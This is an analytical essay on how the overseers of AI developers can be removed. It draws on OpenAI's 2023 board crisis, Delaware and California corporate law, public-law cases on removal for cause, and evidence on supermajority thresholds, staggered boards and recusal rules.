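On Monday Sutskever signed the employees' letter. He later testified that he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. His switch did not by itself decide the matter, because D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still three of the four directors and could have outvoted or even removed him. Under the 2016 text, nobody outside the board could remove any of the three, but they could not make employees stay.

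According to Sutskever, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the company's mission. He recalled that Toner answered very directly that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think this was one of them. The disagreement mattered because the threat to leave could sway only directors who were unwilling to let the company collapse.

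Altman returned as chief executive within days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his, and Taylor and Summers joined him. Brockman also returned to the company. Neither he nor Altman got his board seat back immediately, but Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

### What other voting rules could have changed

Requiring two-thirds of the members in office would not have changed the removals, because four votes would still have been enough. A three-quarters threshold would have required five votes out of six and protected Toner, Altman and Brockman. The four directors could still have fired Altman as chief executive by a simple majority, but only at a meeting he could attend, and he would have remained a director.

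A rule barring directors from voting on their own removal would have hurt Toner most. Without her vote, the three insiders would have held three of the five remaining votes, a majority they lacked on the full board. The four directors who removed Altman had enough votes with or without such a rule.

Filling the three empty seats would have raised a simple majority to five votes out of nine. That could have prevented both the threat to Toner and the firing of Altman, depending on who took the seats. But the board was evenly split, so neither side could easily fill the seats without the other's agreement.

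A right to a hearing might have changed how people received the decision. Field and Lopatto reported that Toner testified that neither Altman nor Brockman had a chance to give their side, and that the board did not pull their personnel files. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had relied on Murati's word for several accusations without checking them with the people concerned. Murati said the board had not followed a process that could be trusted. A hearing could have produced a better-supported case for the firing, but it would also have given Altman time to rally employees and investors before the vote.

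No removal threshold could have stopped the staff from leaving or Microsoft from hiring them. The threat of those departures also affected the choice of new directors, although the sitting board formally had the power to choose them. During the negotiations, Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a "configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work.

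## Choosing who may remove an overseer and on what grounds

Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, only the directors could remove a director, and they needed no reason. A drafter can instead give this power to someone else or limit the grounds for removal. Each choice can be abused in a different way, because overseers have to satisfy whoever can remove them.

| Who can remove | Whom the overseer answers to | How they could abuse the power |
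|---|---|---|
| Fellow members | A majority of colleagues | A faction expels its critics |
| The appointing body | The parent board or the trustees | It replaces anyone who stops agreeing with it |
| Investors | Whoever controls most of the votes | They remove an overseer who delays a profitable product |
| A court | A judge applying a legal standard | Opponents with money wear an overseer down with lawsuits |
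| A state attorney general | An elected official | The official threatens overseers for political reasons, or ignores a captured board |

### Stockholders and share classes in Delaware

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law fills the gaps in their own rules and sometimes overrides them. Section 141(k) of the state's General Corporation Law lets the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote in director elections remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause.

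The law firm Thompson Hine's guide *Avoiding Tripwires* lists two exceptions to stockholders' power to remove directors without cause. If the board is staggered, stockholders need cause unless the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, provides otherwise. The second exception applies under cumulative voting, which lets stockholders put all their votes behind one candidate. A minority large enough to elect a director this way can block that director's removal without cause, unless the stockholders remove the entire board.

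Delaware courts have repeatedly struck down company rules that required cause for removing directors when neither exception applied, as in the *VAALCO Energy* case of 2015. A drafter who wants for-cause protection for the directors of a Delaware stock company therefore normally has to stagger the board.

Share classes can also keep investors from removing directors. If one class elects particular directors, section 141(k) lets only that class vote on removing them without cause. A nonprofit or trust that holds a special class of shares can therefore protect the directors it chooses from other stockholders. But this rule covers only removal without cause, so the certificate should also specify who may remove those directors for cause. Otherwise investors could argue that they have a vote.

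If the body that appoints overseers can also remove them, a faction could control the overseers by capturing that body. For example, a faction that controlled the OpenAI Foundation's board could also replace OpenAI Group's directors.

Directors of a Delaware stock company cannot expel one another. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* calls this rule well established and cites *Kurz v. Holbrook*, a 2010 case in which the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk the board. The rule protects only board seats. A majority of directors can usually still change a committee's members, so a director could be removed from a safety committee and remain on the board.

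### Nonprofits whose directors can expel one another

A Delaware nonprofit has no stockholders, so section 141(j) gives their role to its voting members unless its certificate provides otherwise. If the nonprofit doesn't define its members, section 102(a)(4) treats the people entitled to elect its directors as the members. When a board elects its own directors, the directors are therefore the members and can remove one another, as they could under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws.

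California's default rule for charities, section 5222 of its Corporations Code, also lets a majority of the directors in office remove a colleague without cause if the charity has no voting members. If it has voting members, they hold that power instead. The charity's rules may let an outside person or organisation designate a director. By default, that outsider can remove the director at will, and nobody else can do so without cause unless the outsider agrees in writing.

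Section 5221 lets a board declare a seat vacant on narrower grounds:

- a final court order has declared the director to be of unsound mind;
- a court has convicted the director of a felony;
- a final judgment has found that the director breached a director's legal duties;
- the director has missed a set number of meetings, if the bylaws contained that rule when the director was elected;
- the director no longer meets a qualification that was in force when the current term began.

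The District of Columbia's nonprofit law, D.C. Code *§ 29-406.08*, has a very similar list. Most of these grounds depend on a court record or an attendance sheet, so a faction would find them hard to invent. But in a California charity without voting members, a faction with a majority doesn't need these grounds, because it can use section 5222 instead. A drafter who wants the short list to protect overseers has to make it the only way to remove them.

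These California sections govern charities formed in California, but the OpenAI Foundation was formed in Delaware. California's attorney general still supervises charitable assets in the state and reached a separate agreement with OpenAI in 2025.

### Removal by a court or at an attorney general's request

In 2009, Delaware gave the Court of Chancery the power to remove directors, according to Fox Rothschild's *Challenges to Director Elections, Appointments, Removals or Resignations Under Section 225*. Under Section 225(c), a court must already have convicted the director of a felony connected with the director's duties to the company, or have ruled that the director breached the duty of loyalty to it. The company, or a stockholder suing on its behalf, must then bring a second case, in which the Court of Chancery must find that the director did not act in good faith and that removal is necessary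 to avoid irreparable harm to the company.

In *Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael* (2012), a company asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to remove a director under this section. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Discusses Director Removal Statute* reports that the court seriously doubted that it could remove anyone without the earlier conviction or judgment. This procedure is unlikely to threaten an overseer who votes to delay a model, but it is also too slow to deal with one who is selling secrets to a competitor.

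California makes court removal easier. Under section 5223, a court can remove a charity's director for fraudulent or dishonest acts, gross abuse of authority or discretion, or breach of a director's duties, and can bar the removed director from re-election for a time. The court needs no earlier judgment, and a single director can bring the case. This helps an honest director who is outnumbered. It also lets a faction without enough votes to remove a critic take the critic to court, though it would have to prove its accusations.

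California's attorney general can bring the same kind of case or join one that someone else has started, and must be notified when someone else sues. This power matters most once a faction controls every seat, because no director is then likely to sue. The attorney general has to persuade a judge, which limits the damage that a politically motivated official can do. But an investigation can pressure overseers long before a judge rules, and section 5223 does not oblige the attorney general to act against a captured board.

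### Defining and judging cause

The strength of a for-cause rule depends on what counts as cause and who decides whether the overseer's conduct meets the definition.

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about which posts to remove from its social networks. Under the board's charter, members serve three-year terms, and the trustees of a separate trust can remove them early for breaking a code of conduct, but not for the members' decisions about content. An AI developer could adapt this rule to forbid removing an overseer for voting against a release or for dismissing a chief executive.

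The design has two weak points. The trustees decide whether a member has broken the code, but Meta created and funds the trust and chose its first trustees. A vague code could also undo the protection. If it required members to be "constructive", for example, trustees could present disagreement with a decision as misconduct.

Delaware's courts have drawn a similar line between misconduct and disagreement. In *Campbell v. Loew's* (1957), the Court of Chancery considered charges against two directors of a film company during a fight for control. It held that a planned campaign of harassment against the company's officers could be cause for removal, but that wanting to take control of the company or failing to cooperate with its president was not. The court also required specific charges, adequate notice and a full opportunity to respond.

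Notice gives an overseer time to find documents and witnesses. A hearing may expose a weak accusation before anyone acts on it. If the people removing an overseer must give written reasons, they cannot switch to a better explanation after someone sues, and a court knows what it has to review. None of these steps helps much if the majority has already decided and the rules allow removal at will.

A meeting notice can also mislead. *Bait and Switch Board Meeting Notice Renders Officer Removals Improper* (Walter, 2025) describes *Ghatty v. Mudili*, in which three directors on a five-member board voted to remove the other two from their posts as company officers. The notice met the bylaws' requirements, but the court held that it was inequitable and the removals therefore improper. To avoid such a dispute, bylaws can require the notice to name the overseer and state the charges.

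### Why a US AI regulator may have no protection

American public lawyers have argued over the same questions for a century. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt gave no such reason. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary.

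The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). It reasoned that the FTC's work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" rather than executive, so Congress could limit the president's power to remove commissioners. Congress gave the members of many other agencies similar protection.

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled that decision by six votes to three. In March 2025 President Donald Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter and another FTC commissioner, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who exercise it. The dissenters argued that the history was much less clear and that the decision unsettled more than a century of law and practice.

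A federal AI regulator that could enforce its decisions would almost certainly fall under this ruling. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the court treats issuing rules that bind private parties, judging cases inside the agency and suing in federal court as executive acts. A commission that licensed models or ordered companies to withdraw them would need at least one of these powers. The president could then dismiss any commissioner who refused to approve a favoured company's model.

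Congress could still make such a commission harder to control by requiring a quorum, a supermajority for decisions, or Senate consent to appointments, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. These rules can stop an agency from acting, but they cannot keep a dissenting commissioner in office, and an agency without a quorum cannot restrain anyone.

Members of a body that only tested models and published its findings might still be protected from removal, because the court did not decide whether its ruling covers agencies that exercise no executive power. Congress may therefore have to choose between an AI agency that is independent and one that can enforce its decisions. State regulators are governed by their own state constitutions, and the ruling does not stop a private company from protecting its overseers from removal.

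### What "for cause" meant for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Supreme Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). They serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause", a phrase the statute does not define. Trump had tried to fire one of them, Lisa Cook, over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. She denies it.

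The government argued that no court could review the president's finding of cause, that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence counted as cause, and that a court could not keep a governor in office while the case continued. The majority rejected all three arguments because any one of them would have turned removal for cause into removal at will. Private bylaws can have the same gaps, so a drafter should provide for outside review, define cause narrowly and say who holds the seat during a dispute.

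The court called for a "substantial threshold" for cause, which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties, but it did not define cause fully. The main test is whether the stated reason shows that the person is unfit for the post, or whether the president merely wants a "more congenial" replacement. That test would suit overseers of AI developers well, although a court interpreting a company's bylaws would not have to adopt it.

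Cook kept her seat on the narrower ground that Trump had not given her proper notice or a chance to respond. The court required an explanation of the evidence, a way to answer it and a deadline, but not a full trial. The vote was five to four. Justice Clarence Thomas thought the alleged fraud was sufficient cause. Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that the majority had settled hard questions too early in the case, and saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The majority justified the difference from *Slaughter* by pointing to the early national banks, which Congress had deliberately kept free of presidential control. An AI regulator has no obvious counterpart from that period.

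The White House then set up a three-person committee of inquiry to hear the allegations. Its members are Trump's top economic adviser and two other officials whom Trump chose for their posts, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). In November 2026 Cook declined to attend the committee's December hearing, and her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made. The committee will advise Trump on whether there is cause to remove her, and he will decide. A hearing before the remover's own subordinates produces a record that a court can examine, but it is a poor substitute for a hearing before an independent panel.

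### Central bank governors in Europe

The European Union's Court of Justice has the final say on whether there is cause to dismiss the governor of a euro-area country's central bank. These governors help to set interest rates as members of the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB). Under Article 14.2 of the ECB's statute, a government can dismiss a governor only if the governor no longer fulfils the conditions for performing the job or is guilty of serious misconduct. The governor has two months to challenge the decision in court. The Governing Council can also bring a challenge, even if the governor does not.

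The statute goes further for the six members of the ECB's Executive Board, who run the bank from day to day. Only the court can remove them, at the request of the Governing Council or the Executive Board.

The court applied Article 14.2 to Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of Latvia's central bank. In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption bureau detained him on suspicion of taking a bribe, which he denied. It released him but barred him from performing his duties, and both he and the ECB sued.

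Latvia argued that temporarily banning the governor from office during a criminal investigation was not a dismissal. The court disagreed, since a government could otherwise get around the rule by suspending a governor instead. In February 2019 it annulled the ban because Latvia had not supplied enough evidence of serious misconduct, but it did not decide whether the governor had taken a bribe.

A company's rules could have the same loophole. If they require cause to remove an overseer but let a majority suspend one at will, a faction can keep a critic out of important meetings without removing them. Suspension should therefore require the same grounds as removal and carry the same right of challenge.

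### Who can challenge a removal, and who sits meanwhile

Under the Delaware Code's *§ 225. Contested election of directors* (2012), any stockholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery to decide whether a director's removal was valid. For a nonprofit, voting members take the place of stockholders. The removed director can sue, but employees, customers and the public cannot. If the remaining directors of a self-perpetuating nonprofit all belong to the faction behind the removal, the removed director may be the only person able and willing to use this procedure. The attorney general would then be the main alternative.

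These cases move quickly by the standards of civil courts. In *Dalby v. Kastner*, some board members used the company's own lawyers and funds to oust a director. The trial took place less than three months after the complaint, and the court held the ouster invalid, according to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Determines Proper Board Membership* (2025). But in September 2026 the court rejected a director's challenge in *Freiberg v. Xonar Technology* on documents alone, according to Delaware Litigation's *Section 225*.

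A ruling can take longer than three months even if the trial is held within that time. The court numbers its cases in order each year. *Dalby* was number 136 of 2025 and *Freiberg* number 93 of 2026, which suggests that both began early in the year, and the decisions came on 29 August and 15 September. An AI developer could release several models in that time, and although the court can restore a director to the board, it cannot recall a model whose weights are already public.

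California law sets a faster timetable. Section 5617 of the Corporations Code requires a court to set a hearing on a disputed election or appointment to a charity's board within five days of the complaint, unless there is good cause for a later date. The section does not mention removals, so a removed director might have to challenge the appointment of a successor instead.

During a Delaware case over a removal, the Court of Chancery often issues a status quo order, which settles who runs the company until judgment and usually bars unusual steps, such as issuing shares or changing the bylaws. The order can therefore interrupt a capture after the first removal, even if the ousted director stays out until the case is decided. Public officials have been treated less consistently during their court cases, as the Congressional Research Service shows for American officials.

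| Official | Body | Position during the case |
|---|---|---|
| Lisa Cook | Federal Reserve | In office, under an order she won 15 days after the dismissal letter |
| Rebecca Slaughter | FTC | Out, after the Supreme Court blocked her reinstatement |
| Gwynne Wilcox and Cathy Harris | Two federal boards for labour and civil service disputes | Out, after the Supreme Court blocked their reinstatement |
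| Shira Perlmutter | US Copyright Office | In office, after the Supreme Court declined to intervene |
| Ilmārs Rimšēvičs | Bank of Latvia | Out for a year, though the court let him name an alternate to the ECB's Governing Council after five months |

In the case of Wilcox and Harris, the Supreme Court thought that letting a removed official keep exercising executive power risked more harm than keeping out one the president had wrongly removed. For an AI overseer, keeping out a wrongly removed member may be the greater harm, because a faction that removes a critic gains most if that critic misses the next vote.

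Bylaws could delay a removal for 30 days or, if the overseer sues within that time, until the court's first ruling. The overseer would keep a vote and access to documents until then. If an overseer is doing real harm, the bylaws could allow immediate suspension with a judge's permission, but keep the seat empty while the case continues. A nonprofit or a trust has more freedom to adopt such a delay than a stock company, whose stockholders get their power of removal from statute.

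## Setting the removal threshold

A removal threshold determines how many members an attacker must win over or corrupt to remove a good overseer, and how many colleagues a bad overseer needs on their side to stay. On a nine-member board where everyone votes, including the overseer facing removal, these two numbers add up to nine. Adding a vote to the threshold to protect good overseers therefore means a bad one needs one fewer colleague to stay.

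The table also gives a rough estimate of this drawback, assuming that each of the eight colleagues decides independently and has a 30% chance of voting to remove a good overseer and a 20% chance of refusing to remove a bad one.

| Threshold | Votes needed to remove | Colleagues needed to shield | Chance a good overseer goes | Chance a bad overseer stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 5 | 4 | 5.8% | 5.6% |
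| Two-thirds | 6 | 3 | 1.1% | 20% |
| Three-quarters | 7 | 2 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Unanimity of the others | 8 | 1 | Under 0.01% | 83% |

Raising the threshold from a simple majority to two-thirds cuts the risk of removing a good overseer by about four-fifths. If attempts to remove good and bad overseers are equally common, this increase is worthwhile when losing a good overseer does at least three times as much harm as keeping a bad one. Raising the threshold further, to three-quarters, is worthwhile only if losing a good overseer does about 29 times as much harm.

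These percentages mean little on a board with a faction, because the faction's members don't decide independently. If a chief executive can rely on three of the nine votes, removing a critic takes two more under a simple majority, three under two-thirds, four under three-quarters and five under unanimity. A drafter can estimate the largest group likely to vote together and set the threshold above that group's size.

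Bad overseers can also protect one another. It takes five of them to block a removal under a simple majority, four under two-thirds and three under three-quarters. Under unanimity it takes only two, since neither will vote to remove the other.

### Simple majority

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide and other grave crimes. Under Article 46 of its founding statute, its member states can remove the prosecutor for serious misconduct, a serious breach of duty or inability to do the job, "by an absolute majority of the States Parties". That means more than half of all 125 member states, including those that don't vote, so removal takes 63 votes.

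In July 2026 the member states of the International Criminal Court removed its prosecutor, Karim Khan, after an aide accused him of sexual misconduct, which he denies. The vote was 82 to 13, with 15 abstentions (Dockery and Sinico, 2026, *ICC votes to dismiss Chief Prosecutor Karim Khan*). Khan had obtained arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister, and the United States was campaigning to dismantle the court. Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the court, wrote that a removal in these circumstances raised legitimate concern about the court's independence. Khan's lawyer said that Khan never had a fair opportunity to be heard and that the states had defied the judges who examined the evidence (ABA Journal, *Top prosecutor for International Criminal Court ousted following sexual misconduct investigation*).

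Just Security's *The Court That Removed Its Own Prosecutor* defends the decision. It points out that the panel of judges had only an advisory role and heard no witnesses, and that 82 votes could not have come from any two of the court's regional groups. The two largest groups, Africa and Latin America and the Caribbean, have 61 members between them, two short of an absolute majority, so even the lowest threshold requires support from at least three regions. On a board of nine, five people with the same employer or investor could meet that threshold on their own unless the seats belong to different constituencies.

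### Two-thirds

The ICC's judges have more protection than its prosecutor. Two-thirds of the other judges must recommend a judge's removal, and two-thirds of the member states must then approve it. With all 18 judges in office, that means 12 votes out of 17, then 84 out of 125. The 82 states that removed Khan would have been two votes short of removing a judge, even though they made up 86% of the states that voted yes or no.

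Someone trying to oust a good judge has to win both the vote of the judge's colleagues and the vote of the states. The same rule keeps a bad judge in office if six colleagues or 42 states vote no or abstain. An AI developer could copy this design by letting an overseer's colleagues propose a removal and requiring an outside body to confirm it. A faction that had captured the board would still need votes from people it did not appoint to remove an overseer.

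Only the judges of the European Court of Human Rights can dismiss one of their colleagues. Rule 7 allows a dismissal only if "the other elected judges in office, meeting in plenary session" decide by a two-thirds majority that the judge no longer meets the conditions of the post. The court has one judge for each of its 46 member states, so with every seat filled a dismissal takes 30 votes out of 45. Because the majority is calculated from all the other judges in office, opponents can block a dismissal by staying away. Any judge can start the procedure, so a small group cannot keep a complaint off the agenda.

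OpenAI uses two-thirds for dismissing its chief executive, which protects the person whom the overseers are supposed to check.

### What two-thirds has meant for impeachment

In the United States, the House of Representatives impeaches, or formally accuses, a federal official by a simple majority. Removal then requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impeachment Process in the Senate* (2024) explains. The House's *List of Individuals Impeached by the House of Representatives* records 22 impeachments since 1797.

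| Officials | Impeachments | Convicted | Acquitted | Ended without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 15 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Presidents | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Others | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 8 | 9 | 5 |

Of the 15 impeached judges, 11 lost their seats, including three who resigned before a verdict. The charges against the convicted judges included bribery, perjury and tax evasion. Senators of either party usually have little reason to defend a corrupt district judge, but a president can count on support from their own party. In 1868 the Senate fell one vote short of removing Andrew Johnson, voting 35 to 19, according to *The Senate Votes on a Presidential Impeachment*, a page on the Senate's website. In 2021 it voted 57 to 43 to convict Donald Trump, ten short of the 67 votes required, according to Ballotpedia's *Impeachment of Donald Trump, 2021*.

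The record suggests that a two-thirds vote is achievable when the evidence is strong and the accused has no faction behind them. But the record is far from a controlled test, because the House decides which cases reach the Senate and other officials may resign before the House votes. Cases also stop at the simple-majority stage in the House. EconoTimes' *House Sends Hegseth Impeachment Resolution to Judiciary Committee in 211-204 Vote* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the House voted 211 to 204 to send charges against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to a committee, which avoided an immediate vote on them.

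The Senate's rule also counts only the senators present, a weakness that the two international courts avoid. The 57 votes against Trump would have been enough to convict him if 15 of the 43 senators who voted to acquit had been absent.

### Three-quarters and unanimity

On a nine-member board, a three-quarters threshold requires seven votes if the rule counts every member. If the rule excludes the overseer facing removal, three-quarters of the remaining eight is six, and two-thirds of eight, rounded up, is also six. Excluding that member while raising the fraction from two-thirds to three-quarters therefore leaves the requirement at six votes. Rounding can also make a threshold stricter than its percentage suggests. Anthropic has a rule set at 85%, which would require eight votes on a board of nine.

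Under Article 18 of its statute, the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, can dismiss a judge only if, "in the unanimous opinion of the other members", the judge no longer fulfils the required conditions. The court has 15 judges, so an attacker would have to win over 14 people to remove one, but a single dissenting colleague is also enough to keep a bad judge in office. The court has never dismissed anyone under this rule.

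Other parts of the statute make that protection less dangerous. Judges serve nine-year terms, with five terms ending every three years, and the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council choose their successors. A bad judge can stay until the term ends but needs support from outside the court to win another. Unanimity would be much riskier on a self-perpetuating board, where a friend who blocks an overseer's removal can also vote to reappoint them.

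### Delaware's limits on supermajorities

A drafter may not be free to choose among these thresholds. Nutrisystem, a weight-loss company incorporated in Delaware, had a bylaw that required a vote of two-thirds of its voting stock to remove a director. In *Frechter v. Zier* (2017), the Court of Chancery struck it down because section 141(k) lets the holders of a majority of the shares remove directors, and a bylaw could not take that power away. According to K&L Gates' *Chancery Court Decision, Invalidating Supermajority Director Removal Bylaw, Has Broad Implications* (2017), the decision could affect other supermajority bylaws.

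The choice of document therefore matters. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Frechter v. Zier* (2017) reads the opinion as guidance on which supermajority rules must appear in the certificate of incorporation and which can appear in the bylaws alone. Section 102(b)(4) lets a certificate require a larger stockholder vote than the statute does, so the certificate is the safer place for a removal threshold. Section 242(b)(4) also protects such a provision by requiring the same larger vote to amend or repeal it.

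*Frechter* concerned stockholder votes. Section 141(b) lets either the certificate or the bylaws require more than a simple majority for decisions by the directors themselves, such as dismissing a chief executive or changing a committee's members. In a nonprofit whose directors are also its voting members, removal is a members' decision, so a drafter should put the threshold in the certificate there too.

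The statute does less to constrain a trust or nonprofit that holds a special class of shares. If one holder owns the whole class, a threshold for that class has no effect, because the holder always has 100% of the votes. The outcome depends on the vote inside the trust or nonprofit, where its members decide whether to use the shares to remove a director.

### The case for entrenching overseers

The argument for a high threshold has four steps.

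1. Overseers exist to keep a promise that the developer made earlier, such as not releasing a model that fails its safety tests.
2. People who would gain from breaking the promise will sometimes have a majority.
3. Overseers who expect to lose their seats for saying no will say it less often.
4. Removing an overseer should therefore take more votes than those people can usually gather.

Ernesto Dal Bó (2006) formalises part of this argument in *Committees with supermajority voting yield commitment with flexibility*. A committee may do best by sticking to a policy announced in advance, even though its members will later be tempted to abandon it. Under simple majority rule they abandon it too easily, while a fixed rule prevents them from responding to an emergency. Under a supermajority rule, too few members vote to change the policy when the temptation is modest, but nearly all do after a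 large enough shock. For removals, this favours a threshold of two-thirds or three-quarters over unanimity, which lets one member block a removal even when all the others are persuaded.

The weakest part of the argument for a high threshold is the assumption that the old promise is still worth keeping. AI developers' safety tests go out of date quickly, and an overseer may insist on one that no longer measures anything useful. A high threshold also guards only against people who need votes on the board. It doesn't stop a chief executive from withholding information or an employer from offering an overseer a better job.

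### The case against it

In *Counting the Many* (2014), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues that supermajority rules give some votes more weight than others. Under a two-thirds rule on a board of nine, four members can keep a colleague whom the other five want to remove. Schwartzberg disputes the usual defense that such rules protect minorities. She argues that they protect whoever benefits from the status quo, who may already be powerful, and that vulnerable minorities can rarely count on having enough votes to veto a change.

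Part of this objection is weaker for overseers than for citizens. Citizens have a claim to equal political power, but overseers hold their votes to serve a mission, so making those votes harder to use does not wrong them. The concern about who benefits still applies fully, because the minority with the veto may be the chief executive's allies.

Schwartzberg prefers majority rule with procedures that slow it down and make people deliberate. A board could follow this advice by requiring two simple-majority votes three months apart, with a hearing in between. That would stop a removal made in anger or after one misleading presentation, and it would give outsiders time to react. But a stable faction of five could still remove an overseer by voting the same way twice.

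In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, the legal scholars Levinson and Sachs (2015) point out that politicians can entrench themselves without changing formal rules, by passing policies that strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents. They argue that these methods are continuous with formal entrenchment, and ask why public law condemns formal entrenchment while ignoring or excusing the other methods. On a developer's board, a chief executive who controls directors' information, staff and future job prospects may be harder to remove than an overseer who can be removed only by a two-thirds vote. In that case, lowering the threshold for removing overseers would increase the power of the chief executive, who is already more entrenched.

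That reply doesn't answer the complaint that protected overseers are unaccountable. The best available answer is to limit how long the protection lasts. If overseers serve fixed terms and outsiders choose their successors, a bad overseer protected by a high threshold can do harm for years but not indefinitely.

### Evidence from staggered boards

Researchers have not measured how removal thresholds affect the oversight of AI. The closest large body of evidence is on staggered boards, which also keep directors in office against the wishes of a current majority. If a third of the directors stand for election each year, a hostile buyer must normally win two annual elections to replace most of the board.

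Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, studied hostile bids for American companies from 1996 to 2000. Some targets had an effective staggered board, meaning one that a buyer could not get around by adding seats or removing directors early. Of these targets, 61% stayed independent, against 34% of the others. The first bidder succeeded in 14% of bids for them, against 34% of bids for the others. Over the nine months after a bid, an effective staggered board reduced stockholders' returns by about 8 to 10%.

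This is strong evidence that staggered terms keep directors in place, but weaker evidence that they harm companies, because the sample contains only companies that received a hostile bid. It would miss any benefit to the many companies that never received one.

*Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2017) used data from 1978 to 2015 to track how companies' value changed after they adopted or abandoned a staggered board, rather than comparing companies that may have differed from the start. It found no evidence that staggered boards reduced value. Companies that did a lot of research, or depended heavily on the loyalty of employees, customers or suppliers, tended to be worth more with one. The researchers attribute this to protected directors' ability to make credible long-term commitments. But companies choose when to change their boards, and whatever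 prompts the change may also affect their value.

Two later lines of work used legal changes that companies had not chosen. In 2010 the Delaware Court of Chancery weakened staggered boards in a ruling on the gas company Airgas, and the state's Supreme Court reversed it weeks later. *How do staggered boards affect shareholder value?* (Cohen and Wang, 2013) compared share prices around the two rulings and concluded that investors thought staggered boards reduced value. *Do staggered boards harm shareholders?* (Amihud and Stoyanov, 2017) found that excluding very small companies made the result statistically insignificant.

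The other legal change came in 1990, when Massachusetts imposed staggered boards on companies incorporated there. *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* (Daines, Li and Wang, 2021) found that the affected companies became more valuable, invested more and produced more patents. The gains were concentrated in innovative companies. *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (Amihud, Schmid and Solomon, 2018) concluded that staggered boards have no significant effect on average, because they help some companies and harm others.

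The studies give little support to a general rule that protecting directors is good or bad. The Massachusetts result is some evidence that protection helps people keep long-term commitments, the point most relevant to AI overseers. But all of these studies measure value to stockholders, and an overseer who delays a dangerous model may reduce that value by doing the job well. Staggered boards also mainly protect directors from outside buyers, whereas the threat comes from colleagues when a board is captured one member at a time.

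### Would the threshold survive a vote on itself?

A threshold offers little protection if the people it restrains can vote to lower it. Barberà and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a voting rule self-stable if no other rule could defeat it in a vote held under the existing rule. In their model, people do not know what proposals they will face later, so each person has a favourite size of majority and likes other sizes less the further they are from it.

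Suppose four members of a nine-member board want removals to require five votes, three want six and two want seven. The board uses the same threshold for removals and for changes to its rules.

| Current threshold | Members who want it lower | Members who want it higher | Votes needed to change it | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | No |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | No |
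| 8 | 9 | 0 | 8 | No |

Only the two-thirds rule survives, so a stricter rule is not always more durable. A simple majority would vote to abandon simple-majority removal, and the seven members who think three-quarters is too high have exactly enough votes to lower it.

Barberà and Jackson found that in some groups no rule passes this test. But if a group can set a separate threshold for changing its rules, at least one self-stable combination of thresholds always exists. On the board above, a removal threshold of seven would stay in place if changing it took eight votes.

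The test shows whether a rule will last with the present members, not whether it is a good rule. A board made up entirely of a chief executive's allies could have stable rules. The result can also change with each new appointment. Suppose a board requires six votes to remove a member but only five to amend its rules, and four members want to lower the removal threshold to five. If someone who agrees with them replaces a member who favours six, the five can lower the threshold and start removing their opponents. If amendments also took six votes, the faction would need a second such replacement first.

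## Deciding who must abstain from a removal vote

Members with a personal stake in a removal may not judge it fairly, which is a good reason to require them to abstain. But if recused members are left out of the total, a faction that cannot lower the removal threshold may still be able to reduce the number of votes it needs by making some of its opponents abstain.

### How recusal changes the count

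The table shows how many votes make up two-thirds as more members drop out of the total.

| Members in office | Everyone counts | Target left out | Target and one ally left out | Target and two allies left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

On a seven-member board, excluding only the target from the vote lowers the requirement from five votes to four, a bare majority of the board. On a nine-member board, doing so doesn't change the requirement, but excluding one more member lowers it to five, so a faction of five can remove the target on its own.

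That faction needs only one successful conflict claim to take control of the whole board. Once it has removed its first opponent, eight members remain. The next target is automatically excluded from the count, and two-thirds of the other seven rounds up to five, which the faction already has. If the faction fills the empty seat with an ally instead, it has the six votes it needs out of eight.

The bylaws can prevent this by counting every member in office in the total, recused or not. Barring the target from voting then makes no difference, because removal takes the same number of votes either way.

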